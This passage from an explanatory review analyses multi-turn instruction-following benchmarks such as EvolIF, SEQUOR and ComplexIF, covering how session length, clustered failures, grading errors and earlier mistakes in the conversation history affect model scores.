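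That correlation is less impressive than it looks because the smaller sets are part of the full set, so the scores are bound to be similar, and the large gap between the top two models and the rest raises the figure considerably. The order of neighbouring models was less stable. Qwen3-235B was ahead of Kimi-K2 at all four smaller sizes and fell behind only with all 150 sessions. Mistral Large 3 was eighth with 90 and 120 sessions but last with 150.

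Even the order of the top two models depends on which sessions are included. GPT-5 had a stability of 68.42% on the 120-session set and 66.40% on all 150 sessions, so it must have averaged about 58.3% on the other 30. The same calculation gives 58.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, so the two were nearly level on those sessions. On the set of 30 that Jia and colleagues report, GPT-5 led by 9 points. Thirty sessions are enough to tell a strong model from a weak one but too few to rank two strong models.

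GPT-5's lead of 5.59 points is more credible with all 150 sessions, especially since the model also came first on every measure of endurance. But Jia and colleagues give no margins of error, and the differences among Kimi-K2, Qwen3-235B and Grok-4-Fast, or among the bottom three, are too small to rank them.

### Changing the set-up

In the standard test, each model starts with a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets out what the task requires. Jia and colleagues removed it for three models on 50 randomly chosen conversations. Gemini 3 Pro's sessions shortened from 15.64 turns to 10.96, and its stability fell from 61.49% to 52.22%. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost less than one turn and 3 points of stability. Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better without the prompt, lasting 7.72 turns instead of 7.22.

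GPT-5 also depended heavily on the system prompt. In the first version's test, Jia and colleagues found that removing the prompt shortened its sessions from 18.54 turns to 13.56. Both leading models lost nearly five turns, more than the three-turn gap between them in the main results. Anyone comparing EvolIF scores from different sources would need to know that the system prompts were the same.

Which model wrote the user's messages mattered less. GPT-5 lasted between 18.98 and 19.62 turns with each of the three writers. Gemini 3 Pro varied more, from 15.22 turns with DeepSeek-V3.1's messages to 17.98 with GPT-4.1's, but the conversations were different. The first version has a cleaner comparison, in which two writers expressed the same requests and no model had the system prompt. With Gemini-2.5-Flash as the writer instead of GPT-4.1, GPT-5's stability fell from 64.00% to 60.06%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's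 rose from 45.44% to 46.76% and Grok-4-Fast's barely changed. Wording therefore affects the scores, but too little to close the gap between GPT-5 and the other two models.

Jia and colleagues also compared formal and informal users. GPT-5 did about equally well with both. Gemini 3 Pro, MiniMax-M2 and several others did better with formal users, and the remaining models did better with informal ones.

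The models also differ in whether they reason at length before answering. The main test used reasoning versions of Grok-4-Fast and Seed-1.6, but versions of Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B that answer directly. In an experiment reported in the first version of the preprint but omitted from the conference version, Jia and colleagues compared Grok-4-Fast with and without its thinking mode. Thinking raised stability by more than 6 points and made sessions longer. It helped with reply length, punctuation and forbidden words, didn't help with exact keyword counts, and made the model worse at formats and bullet points. Some of the differences in the main table may therefore reflect the mode a model ran in, and a developer's other models might have ranked differently.

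### Is it just a test of long-context ability?

A model might fail late in a session only because it handles long text poorly. To see whether EvolIF measures anything else, Jia and colleagues compared the stability of five models with their scores on LongBench Pro, a benchmark for understanding long documents. The correlation was 0.35, which they call relatively weak. They conclude that EvolIF also requires other abilities, such as meeting several constraints at once and recovering from mistakes.

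| Model | LongBench Pro | EvolIF stability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.61% | 66.40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.82% | 44.42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.77% | 47.47% |
| Kimi-K2 | 55.53% | 48.43% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 53.21% | 54.54% |

Five models are far too few to show whether long-context ability predicts performance on EvolIF. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.35 among five points runs from about −0.77 to 0.94, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. The positive correlation also depends entirely on GPT-5. Without it, the correlation among the other four is −0.88, which would mean that models with better long-context ability do worse on EvolIF.

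Individual models are more informative than the correlation. DeepSeek-V3.2 came second of the five on LongBench Pro and last on EvolIF, so a model can be good at understanding long documents and still fail early in these sessions. This fits the conclusion of Jia and colleagues. It also fits the keyword-count results, since DeepSeek-V3.2 met fewer than a third of those constraints and LongBench Pro doesn't test counting words while writing.

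### The first version and later runs

The November 2025 version was smaller, with 50 conversations instead of 150 and nine constraint groups instead of 12. Some scores had different names, such as "robustness" for stability. Jia and colleagues later replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Medium with Gemini 3 Pro, MiniMax-M2 and Mistral Large 3, and kept the other seven models.

GPT-5 came first in both versions. Its average length rose slightly, from 18.54 turns to 19.32, while its stability fell from 70.31% to 66.40%. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from third in number of successes (6.32) in the first version to seventh (4.62) in the final one. Kimi-K2, Qwen3-235B and Grok-4-Fast overtook it, and MiniMax-M2, which was new in the final version, also ranked above it. Six models in the middle of the first ranking had between 5.48 and 6.32 successes, so a new set of scripts and constraints could easily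 change their order.

All the models in both versions date from 2025, and there appear to be no published EvolIF results for any model released in 2026. Xu and colleagues describe EvolIF in their November 2026 paper, but they tested their 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on ComplexIF. The figure of 19.32 turns therefore shows what a leading model could do in 2025. Nobody seems to have reported whether the existing scripts, at about 30 turns each, are long enough to measure how many turns a current model would last.

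## What does the length of a session reveal about a model's errors?

The length of a session depends on how often the model fails and how its failures are spaced. In the simplest case, failures are independent, meaning the chance of failing is the same on every turn, whatever happened before.

### Expected length when failures are independent

Call the chance of failing a turn q. With a patience of 1, the session lasts 1/q turns on average.

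For higher patience, let L(P) be the average length with patience P. Before the session can end, the model has to fail P − 1 times in a row, which takes L(P − 1) turns on average. On the next turn it either fails, which ends the session, or succeeds, which starts the count again. This gives

L(P) = L(P − 1) + 1 + (1 − q) × L(P)

which rearranges to L(P) = (L(P − 1) + 1)/q. Starting from L(1) = 1/q, the average length for a patience of 3 is 1/q + 1/q² + 1/q³. The general formula is

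L(P) = (q⁻ᴾ − 1)/(1 − q)

*Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k* (Mane, 2023) gives the same formula for the wait until a run of successes, and it applies here with success and failure swapped.

| Chance of failing a turn | Patience 1 | Patience 2 | Patience 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 turns | 6 turns | 14 turns |
| 20% | 5 | 30 | 155 |
| 10% | 10 | 110 | 1,110 |
| 5% | 20 | 420 | 8,420 |

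If failures were independent, halving a low failure rate would double the session length with a patience of 1 but multiply it by nearly eight with a patience of 3. With a patience of 3, good models would therefore have very different session lengths.

Session lengths would also vary widely. Mane also gives the variance, which implies a standard deviation of about 1,108 turns for a 10% failure rate and a patience of 3, almost the same as the average length. Even with 150 sessions, the average length would have a standard error of about 8%.

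### GPT-5 compared with the formula

The first version of EvolIF provides a good test of the formula, because Jia and colleagues report both the length and the number of successes for each setting of patience. They don't make the comparison themselves, so the predictions and failure rates below are new calculations from their published averages. GPT-5 failed 25.24% of its turns with a patience of 3, which gives these predictions:

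| Patience | Predicted length | Observed length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 turns | 8.0 turns |
| 2 | 19.7 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 81.9 | 18.5 |

GPT-5 made its first error later than the formula predicts but reached three failures in a row much sooner than predicted. No other constant failure rate fits both results. A rate of 12.4% matches the observed time to the first failure but predicts a session of 592 turns with a patience of 3. A rate of about 45% matches the observed session length with a patience of 3 but puts the first failure at around turn 2.

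Luck can't explain gaps this large, even with only 50 sessions. Under the formula, the observed length is more than eight standard errors above the expected length with a patience of 1 and more than five below it with a patience of 3.

A turn limit doesn't explain the short sessions either. The survival curves stop at turn 50, and ending every session there would lower the last prediction only to about 38 turns. A limit of 30 turns, the average script length in the later version, would lower it to about 26. Also, if failures were independent, about three-quarters of sessions would still be running after 25 turns, whereas Jia and colleagues report nearly 20%.

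### Failures come in clusters

With a patience of 2, GPT-5 failed 54% of the turns that came straight after a failure. Its sessions averaged 14.08 turns and 11.22 successes, which leaves 2.86 failures. Two of those were the consecutive failures that ended the session, and a success followed each of the other 0.86. On average, then, 1.86 failures per session had another turn after them, and exactly one of those next turns failed, which gives 1/1.86, or 54%.

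The first failure came at turn 8.04 on average, which leaves 6.04 later turns. Of these, 1.86 followed a failure and 4.18 followed a success. GPT-5 failed 0.86 of those 4.18 turns, or 21%. The same calculation for other models gives a similar pattern:

| Model | Failure rate up to and including the first failure | Later turns that follow a success | Later turns that follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
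| GPT-5 | 12% | 21% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18% | 24% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22% | 25% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 28% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 36% | 66% |
| Mistral Medium | 34% | 34% | 76% |

All ten models failed about two to three times as often after a failure as after a success. The calculation assumes that every session ended because the model failed, not because it reached a turn limit.

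Differences in difficulty between scripts can't produce this pattern on their own. Suppose each script had its own constant failure rate q. A session would take 1/q turns on average to reach its first failure, and 1/q failures on average before one was followed by another. The first and last columns of the table would then be equal, however much the scripts differed. For GPT-5 they are 12% and 54%, so something must change within the session.

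Errors also cluster in sessions of fixed length. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 150 tasks, each of which required building a web interface and then revising it four times. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 74.9% of turns. If its results had been independent across turns, it would have passed all five in 23.4% of sessions, but it did so in 37.3%. GPT-5.5 passed all five in 21.3%, compared with an expected 8.7%, and the other six models also exceeded their expected figures.

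Peng and colleagues calculated the expected figures from a separate pass rate for each of the five turns, so a general decline from the first turn to the fifth can't account for the excess. They suggest that some sessions are harder than others, which is plausible here. Failures also carry over between turns because each revision starts from the model's previous code. If the model produces no usable interface, any later turns that depend on it count as failures too.

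The same clustering of failures can make a model look better on one test and worse on another. It increases the number of perfect five-turn sessions, because the failures fall in fewer sessions. But it shortens sessions that end after three failures in a row (a patience of 3), because such runs become more likely.

### Rising difficulty or persistent failure?

A model's errors within a session could have two explanations. One is rising difficulty, where later turns are harder whether or not the model got the previous turn right. The other is persistent failure, where a mistake makes the next one more likely, for example because the model copies its earlier mistake or the user keeps a requirement that the model can't meet.

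The EvolIF averages point more towards persistence than rising difficulty. After its first failure, GPT-5 failed 21% of the turns that followed a success, up from 12% before, so difficulty may have risen somewhat. But it failed far more often, 54% of the time, on turns that followed a failure. Xu and colleagues also found no decline in the solve rate on ComplexIF as conversations got longer, although that test uses ready-made conversations.

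The averages can't distinguish persistent failure from a few hard turns in a row. To do that, researchers would need the result, topic and constraints of every turn from several runs of the same script. For a given turn, such as turn 12 of script 40, they could then compare runs in which the model had failed the previous turn with runs in which it had succeeded. Both groups face the same request, so they should fail at the same rate if rising difficulty is the cause, while the first group should fail more often if failure persists.

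Topic changes could help show why failures persist. A model that keeps failing because it can't count keywords should often recover when the user moves to a topic without that constraint, but changing the topic should help less if the model's earlier mistakes are causing the new ones. EvolIF's scripts already contain many topic changes, and Jia and colleagues have released their code and data, so others could run this comparison.

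A more direct experiment is to edit the model's earlier replies and see whether its later performance changes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into the history of a long task and measured accuracy at turn 100, which held the length constant. Accuracy fell as the share of inserted errors rose. Larger models without a thinking mode had the same weakness. This is good evidence that mistakes in the history can cause new ones, at least in that task.

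Models may also copy specific wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions into the conversation, some from the user and some from the assistant. Across seven open-weight models, more than 75% of wrong choices repeated an error already in the conversation. EvolIF's requests change from turn to turn, so a model can't copy an old answer in quite the same way, but it could copy a faulty format or opening.

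Removing a mistake from the history may not undo its effects. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) studied agents whose actions have lasting consequences, such as changes to a file. Deleting the failed step didn't make the agents more successful. EvolIF has no outside environment for a mistake to damage, but a difficult constraint can remain in force after an edit to the history. An editing experiment should therefore also compare turns that keep the failed constraint with turns that drop it.

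### How stopping on failure distorts the scores

If a model has an independent 50% chance of success on each turn and a patience of 3, its sessions average 14 turns and 7 successes. Pooling the sessions therefore gives the correct success rate of 50%. But its stability averages only about 40%, and its recovery rate about 37%, even though the model has a 50% chance of success after any failure.

Both scores are too low because they weight short and long sessions equally, and one session in eight ends after three straight failures and scores zero on both.

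The pooled success rate avoids this problem because of Wald's identity. If turns are independent and the decision to stop uses only results seen so far, the expected number of successes equals the success rate times the expected number of turns. The stopping rule adds failures at the end of a session, but it also lets sessions with many successes contribute more turns, and over many sessions the two effects cancel out. Pooling would correct the recovery rate in the same way.

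A related bias occurs even without a stopping rule. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, consider a fair coin flipped three times. For each sequence, they calculate the share of heads among the flips that immediately follow a head. The average over sequences with at least one such flip is 5/12, not 1/2. In a sequence such as heads, heads, tails, two flips qualify, but the sequence counts only once. They show that this bias affected a famous study of basketball players, and that correcting it reversed the study's conclusion that streaks of good shooting were an illusion.

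Fixed sessions bias the recovery rate in the opposite direction, upward. By symmetry, the average share of heads after a tail is 7/12, so a model with a 50% chance of success would appear to recover 58% of the time in three-turn sessions. In sessions that end after three failures in a row, the same model's apparent recovery rate would be about 37%. Per-session recovery rates from fixed and self-extending tests therefore aren't comparable.

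The distortion explains only part of GPT-5's low recovery rate. If its failures had been independent, at a rate of 25.24%, its recovery rate should have been about 75%, and the per-session calculation would have lowered that to about 64%. The reported rate was 28.93%, so most of the gap must come from clustering. The reported rate still makes GPT-5 look worse than it was, since in the patience-2 results a success followed 46% of the failures that had another turn after them.

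Clustering also makes the pooled success rate depend on patience. GPT-5's pooled rate was 87.6% with a patience of 1, 79.7% with 2 and 74.8% with 3. If its turns had been independent, the three figures would have been about the same. With higher patience, sessions include more of the difficult period after an error, so the pooled rate describes the model under a particular stopping rule.

Session length also gives a less precise estimate of the failure rate than a count of failed turns. If failures are independent and occur on 10% of turns, 150 sessions with a patience of 3 would contain about 166,500 turns. Estimating the failure rate from the average length would give a relative standard error of about 2.8%, compared with about 0.7% from counting all the failed turns. Length is useful for showing how long a user could continue, but the turn-by-turn results contain much more information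 about the errors.

### Survival curves and cut-off sessions

How steeply a survival curve falls depends on the hazard, which is the risk that a session ends at a given turn once it has reached it. If 80 sessions reach turn 10 and 8 of them end there, the hazard at that turn is 10%. With a patience of 3, the hazard is lower than the risk of a failed reply.

Some sessions stop because they reach a turn limit, the end of the script or a spending limit. The true length of such a cut-off session is unknown, but the session still shows that the model lasted at least that long. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, makes use of this information. It multiplies together the share of sessions that survive each turn, counting only the sessions still under observation:

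S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) for all turns i up to t

Here nᵢ is the number of sessions that reach turn i and dᵢ is the number that end in failure there.

Suppose ten sessions start and two fail at turn 5. Four of the remaining eight reach the end of their scripts at turn 8, and one of the last four fails at turn 10. The estimated survival after turn 10 is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/4), or 60%. Counting the four sessions whose scripts ended as failures would give 30%, and leaving them out would give 50%. Both figures are lower because they ignore the eight turns the model completed without failing in each of those sessions.

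The method assumes that whether a session is cut off is unrelated to how close the model is to failing. Using the same turn limit for every session meets this assumption, but a limit on total text may not, because a model that starts to ramble could reach the limit just before it would have failed.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses the method for conversations that test whether a model stays safe. It counts a conversation as failed at the first reply that scores below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and as cut off if it remains safe for ten turns.

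*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) is a much larger study that adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, a model had to reply "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow", and eating ended the run. The study covered 84,540 runs from eight models under 64 combinations of conditions, such as whether the model was playing a child and whether it could see what others had chosen.

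In 82.4% of the runs, the model waited for all 20 steps. These runs were cut off there, so we don't know how much longer the model would have waited. About 6.2% of runs ended at the first step, and the risk of a run ending was low after that.

The models gave in at different points in a session. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly constant risk of giving in. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had a high risk at the start, while the risk for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked early and again late. A single average would hide these differences, which matter to someone deciding whether to monitor the beginning or the end of a session.

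When many sessions are cut off, the ordinary average length is too low. Researchers can instead report the median, if at least half of the sessions have failed, or a restricted mean, which is the average number of turns completed up to a stated limit. Bogdanov and colleagues report a restricted mean of 16.47 steps. The runs that lasted all 20 steps would alone contribute 16.49 to the mean, so the reported figure is slightly too low for a 20-step limit. They number the steps from 0 to 19, which may explain this.

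The marshmallow task is also an unusual test of endurance because eating the marshmallow is allowed, and a model playing an impatient child may be following its instructions well when it eats. The odds of eating at any given step were 8.65 times as high when the model played a child as when it played an adult. An advantage of the task is that the model gets the same question at every step, so changes in the risk of eating can't come from harder requests.

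Even then, a falling risk doesn't prove that a model becomes more reliable as it continues. Suppose half of all sessions have a 50% risk of ending at each turn and the other half have a 5% risk. The overall risk is 27.5% at turn 1 but only about 8% at turn 5, because most of the high-risk sessions have already ended. The early peak in the marshmallow results could partly result from combining children who give in quickly with adults who don't.

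Research on how long AI agents can work has the same problem. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's risk of failure is the same for each minute a task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task would then square the probability of success. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that comparing different tasks can't show this, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also make the risk appear to fall. Repeated runs and results for each step provide better evidence.

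The same effect makes the rising failure rates in EvolIF more convincing. Sessions on the hardest scripts end first, which should lower the failure rate among those that remain. The models still failed more often after their first error. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of models facing adversarial questions, also found that risk changes during a conversation.

### What grading errors do to session length

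A checker's mistakes can end a session even if the model never makes one. Suppose the checker wrongly fails 2% of correct replies at random. A perfect model would then last 50 turns on average with a patience of 1, 2,550 with a patience of 2 and about 127,000 with a patience of 3. Higher patience strongly protects against random marking errors because the checker rarely makes several in a row.

It gives no protection against an error that repeats. If a grading program can't recognise a valid type of bullet point, it may fail every reply that uses that type. If it does, and the bullet-point constraint applies on every turn, a perfect model lasts exactly three turns. In EvolIF, a change of topic could postpone the end of the session, but the misgraded constraint could come back when the user returned to the old topic.

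For models that do make mistakes, even random marking errors have a large effect on session length. With independent failures and a patience of 3, a model that fails 10% of its turns should last 1,110 turns. If the checker also marks 2% of the model's correct replies as failures, the measured failure rate rises to 11.8% and the expected length drops to 689 turns. Missed failures make sessions longer. If the checker misses one failure in ten, a model that fails 30% of its turns should last about 68 turns instead of about 51.

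Grading error rates can be well above 2% when another model does the marking. Peng and colleagues compared their automatic grader with human judgments on 240 replies. People had passed half of the replies, and the grader wrongly failed 11.7% of those. If such errors were random, a perfect model would last about 9 turns with a patience of 1 and about 712 with a patience of 3. But a grader that misjudges one version of an interface may well misjudge the next for the same reason, which would make the session much shorter.

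Repeated marking errors could also explain some of the clustering in EvolIF. If a checker fails a correct reply and then makes the same mistake on the next turn, the results look the same as those of a model that can't recover. Jia and colleagues don't report an error rate for the programs that mark the replies or for GPT-4.1 as a judge. Reading the last three replies of every session would be a practical check, since that is only 450 replies per model across 150 sessions.

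## Do conversations get harder as they get longer?

A longer session gives a model more chances to fail even if every turn is equally difficult. EvolIF's design assumes that later turns are also harder. Its survival curves can't confirm this, because sessions that end early contribute no data on later turns. Tests with a fixed number of turns are more useful for checking this assumption, since each model keeps answering even in the conversations that are hardest for it.

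### Tests in which accuracy falls

SEQUOR has 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which a simulated user with one of 200 personas asks an everyday question each turn. Its developers extracted 1,446 constraints, such as avoiding pronouns, from real chats and kept only those that suit many kinds of question and that models don't usually meet by default. All versions of the test use the same questions and differ only in their constraints. A language model, GPT-oss-120B, checks each reply, and marking is strict, as in EvolIF.

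Average accuracy across 11 models fell between the first turn and the last in all of these versions:

| Constraints | Average drop | Drop for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One throughout | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, growing to three | 63% | 40% |
| Added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The best model was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and cheap member of its family. The abstract reports a drop of more than 11% for a single constraint, which seems to be this model's result. The average drop was more than twice as large.

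The 63% overstates the effect of length, because the first turn has one constraint and the last has three. Marking errors probably widen the gap. In a separate check, GPT-oss-120B rejected 11.7% of replies meant to satisfy a constraint. If such errors were independent, a perfect model would pass about 88% of turns with one constraint but about 69% with three. The versions with a constant number of constraints measure the effect of length more fairly, and accuracy fell substantially in those too.

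Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested 27 models as customer service agents in six scenarios. The model has to follow a written procedure while a simulated customer, who may be friendly or hostile, reacts to its replies. Following the procedure counts for 80% of the score and the quality of the conversation for 20%. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Scenario | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 |
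|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline refunds | 61.1 | 61.9 | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| Online shopping refunds | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 66.5 |
| Parcel delivery | 59.5 | 60.5 | 60.7 | 60.8 |
| Online education | 67.0 | 69.4 | 71.5 | 73.1 |
| Property services | 64.1 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 56.9 |
| Telephone packages | 65.9 | 66.4 | 64.1 | 62.1 |

Shi and colleagues say that scores in most scenarios follow an inverted U, because models first gain useful information from the customer and later suffer from "context fatigue". The evidence for the early rise is weak, since only online education gained more than one point between turns 1 and 5, and its score kept rising to turn 15. The later fall is larger, between 1.4 and 7.8 points from turn 5 to turn 15, but it appears in only four of the six scenarios, and parcel delivery stayed almost level.

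The cause of the drop is also unclear. A SAGE conversation can end once the customer's problem is resolved, so the ones that reach turn 15 may be the harder disputes. That alone could lower the scores at later turns.

### A test in which accuracy stays level

Xu and colleagues found no such decline on ComplexIF. They divided its 1,245 program-checked tasks almost equally among conversations of 4 to 10 user turns and tested whether the 14 models solved fewer of the longer ones. The share of models solving a task rose by 0.53 percentage points per additional turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so the true effect could be zero. The 95% confidence interval extends down to a loss of about 0.37 points per turn, or roughly 2 points between the shortest and longest conversations, so a decline as steep as those in SEQUOR would have been visible.

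How early a constraint appeared made no consistent difference either. Models met constraints from the opening message about as often as those the user added shortly before the final request.

The number of constraints mattered much more. On average, models solved 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three.

ComplexIF's task filter could hide an effect of length. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. If long conversations make constraints harder to meet, this filter would have removed more of the difficult long tasks and left the easier ones.

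### Why the results differ

Conversation length may explain part of the difference, since ComplexIF stops at 10 turns and SEQUOR continues to 50. Xu and colleagues warn that much longer conversations may behave differently. But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because SEQUOR also shows declines over short stretches. In the versions where the user replaces the constraint every five or ten turns, accuracy falls between one replacement and the next.

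Changes to the constraints don't explain the disagreement either. Accuracy falls in SEQUOR even when a single constraint stays the same for all 50 turns, while ComplexIF adds constraints during the conversation and still shows no effect of length.

A more promising explanation is that the two benchmarks differ in who wrote the earlier replies. In SEQUOR, the model sees its own replies, including any that broke a constraint. In ComplexIF, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the replies in advance, so the tested model's mistakes can't accumulate.

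The tests also differ in when they measure accuracy. SEQUOR first scores the reply to the message that states the constraint. In ComplexIF, the conversation always continues after the user states a constraint, so the final message never contains a new one. If a model's accuracy dropped once, as soon as the constraint was no longer in the latest message, and then stayed level, SEQUOR would record a decline and ComplexIF would not.

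Running SEQUOR with correct replies in the history would help separate these explanations. If accuracy still fell, the model's own mistakes couldn't be the only cause.

### More text to search

A model has to find the relevant constraints in a history that grows with every turn. SEQUOR suggests that a long history isn't enough to cause failure. When the user replaces the constraint at turn 41, average accuracy returns to about its first-turn level, despite the 40 earlier turns. This recovery also makes it unlikely that the later questions are harder, since the questions are the same in every version.

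But after a replacement, accuracy often falls faster than it did after the first turn. A long history may therefore make the model more likely to lose a constraint once the user stops mentioning it.

When a conversation exceeds a model's context window, SEQUOR removes the oldest turns, so for some models the turn that stated the constraint may be gone. This can't explain all of the decline, because accuracy still fell by 27% on average in the version with random changes, where every constraint in force comes from the current message or the previous 15 turns.

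### More constraints at once

Under strict marking, a turn gets harder as constraints accumulate, even if the model remembers all of them, because missing any one fails the whole turn. On ComplexIF, models met between 33.4% and 40.1% of individual constraints whether a task had one, two or three, so each constraint stayed about as hard as more were added. A single message with several constraints can test this without a long conversation.

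Accuracy also depends on when the constraints are added. In the SEQUOR version that adds one every five turns, the third arrives at turn 11. From then on, accuracy is lower than in the version that starts with three constraints, although the number in force is the same. The same gap appears from turn 21 when constraints are added every ten turns.

The added constraints are the more recent ones, so forgetting old messages is a poor explanation for this. SEQUOR suggests that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new ones. Models may also copy the pattern of their previous replies. By turn 11, the history contains ten replies that the model wrote before it received the third constraint.

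### Requests that replace earlier ones

A user who changes their mind leaves two versions of the request in the history, and the model has to work out which one applies. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models on coding, databases, actions and mathematics. In some conversations, the user considered a change to the task and then either adopted or rejected it. Accuracy was 5.55 percentage points lower after an adopted change, and 8.06 points lower after a rejected one, than in conversations where no change was discussed.

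These losses had little to do with the number of turns. When the whole discussion appeared in a single message, accuracy fell by similar amounts, 5.74 and 7.52 points. Working out what the user finally wanted was difficult in either format.

A clarification that changed nothing about the task also lowered multi-turn accuracy by 4.43 points. Spreading the original task over several turns lowered it by 36.30 points, but there the model receives the information piece by piece. An EvolIF message contains a request that the model can answer straight away, so the 36.30-point drop doesn't apply to EvolIF.

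*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also found that models lost accuracy when the user's aims changed during a conversation. In the worst cases, they lost roughly 30% of their single-turn accuracy. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 did worse as the test combined more kinds of change.

Replacing a constraint restores accuracy in SEQUOR, partly because the new constraint appears in the latest message and partly because SEQUOR checks only the constraints in force. A model that keeps obeying a withdrawn constraint loses no marks unless that constraint conflicts with the new one, so the scores may overstate the recovery. EvolIF's scoring has the same limitation.

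### The model's own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* separates the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of length by inserting errors into the model's history. The model receives a list that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user gives one word and the model adds that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

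When the history contains no errors, any loss of accuracy between the first turn and turn 100 must come from the length of the conversation. Smaller models lost accuracy in this condition, while Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B remained nearly perfect. Greater size largely removed the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns, but did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes.

Reasoning before answering made a large difference. With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to seek the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text. They also suggest that the models may approach each turn afresh because the system removes the reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the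 models didn't refer to their previous answers.

Simpler remedies worked less well. Models prompted to reason step by step, without special training for it, still became less accurate as errors accumulated. Asking a model to check its previous total gave mixed results and used up its context window faster. Showing it only the most recent turns helped, but this task requires little more than the latest total. In a test like EvolIF, this could hide a constraint that still applies.

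If reasoning protects GPT-5 in the same way, copied mistakes probably don't explain its clustered failures in EvolIF. Difficult constraints that stay in force would explain them better. The experiment didn't test GPT-5 with errors in its history, though, and adding numbers is much simpler than writing under several constraints.

### Evidence from other models

Later studies show that the problem is not limited to running totals. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. The new errors tended to be structured like the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor a successful check by the model itself was enough to remove the effect.

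*Pigeonholing* reports larger losses for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when the context contained mistakes, of about 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding. Gemini could use up to 2,048 tokens for thinking, so thinking may not always protect a model as it did Qwen3. In smaller models, increasing the number of repeated mistakes from one to five lowered performance by at least another 14%.

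Both these studies concern further attempts at the same problem, so they may overstate the effect in EvolIF, where the request changes every turn.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, used tasks that are closer to an ordinary conversation. In one experiment, the user revealed a mathematics problem piece by piece over four to nine turns. The model saw either the full conversation or only the user's messages. These are the numbers of problems solved, out of 48:

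| Model | With its own replies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41 | 46 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 17 |

The difference for Llama 4 Scout was not statistically significant. Removing the replies also shortens the text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the harm done by mistakes.

Şenol tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B on 100-turn conversations in which the model had to keep track of changing information, such as warehouse stock. Each question had an exact answer, and Şenol kept the difficulty constant. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns. It was 52 to 59 points higher when a correct summary of the current state replaced the history.

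That is strong evidence that the questions themselves weren't the cause. It doesn't show what was, because the summary shortens the text, removes the model's mistakes and supplies the correct state all at once. All three models were also old by the time of the study.

Newer models may be more robust. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding condition, but their accuracy fell more in the other subjects. Those conversations don't show what happens after 50 or 100 turns.

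### Training can flatten the curve

Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, trained models to track which instructions still apply. The method, StateIF, teaches a model to begin its reasoning by listing the user's instructions and their current status, such as active, replaced or withdrawn. The training data came from simulated 30-turn conversations in which the user adds instructions, cancels them or makes temporary exceptions. The model first imitated about 12,900 example turns. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for following the active instructions and listing their status correctly.

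Yang compared the trained models with the originals over the first 30 turns of SEQUOR. The figures show how far the share of fully successful turns fell, in percentage points:

| Model | Original | After StateIF training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.5 | 3.0 |

The original Qwen3-32B began with the highest accuracy of the three untrained models, 73.5%, and finished with the lowest, 41%. A larger model was better at following new constraints but worse at continuing to follow them.

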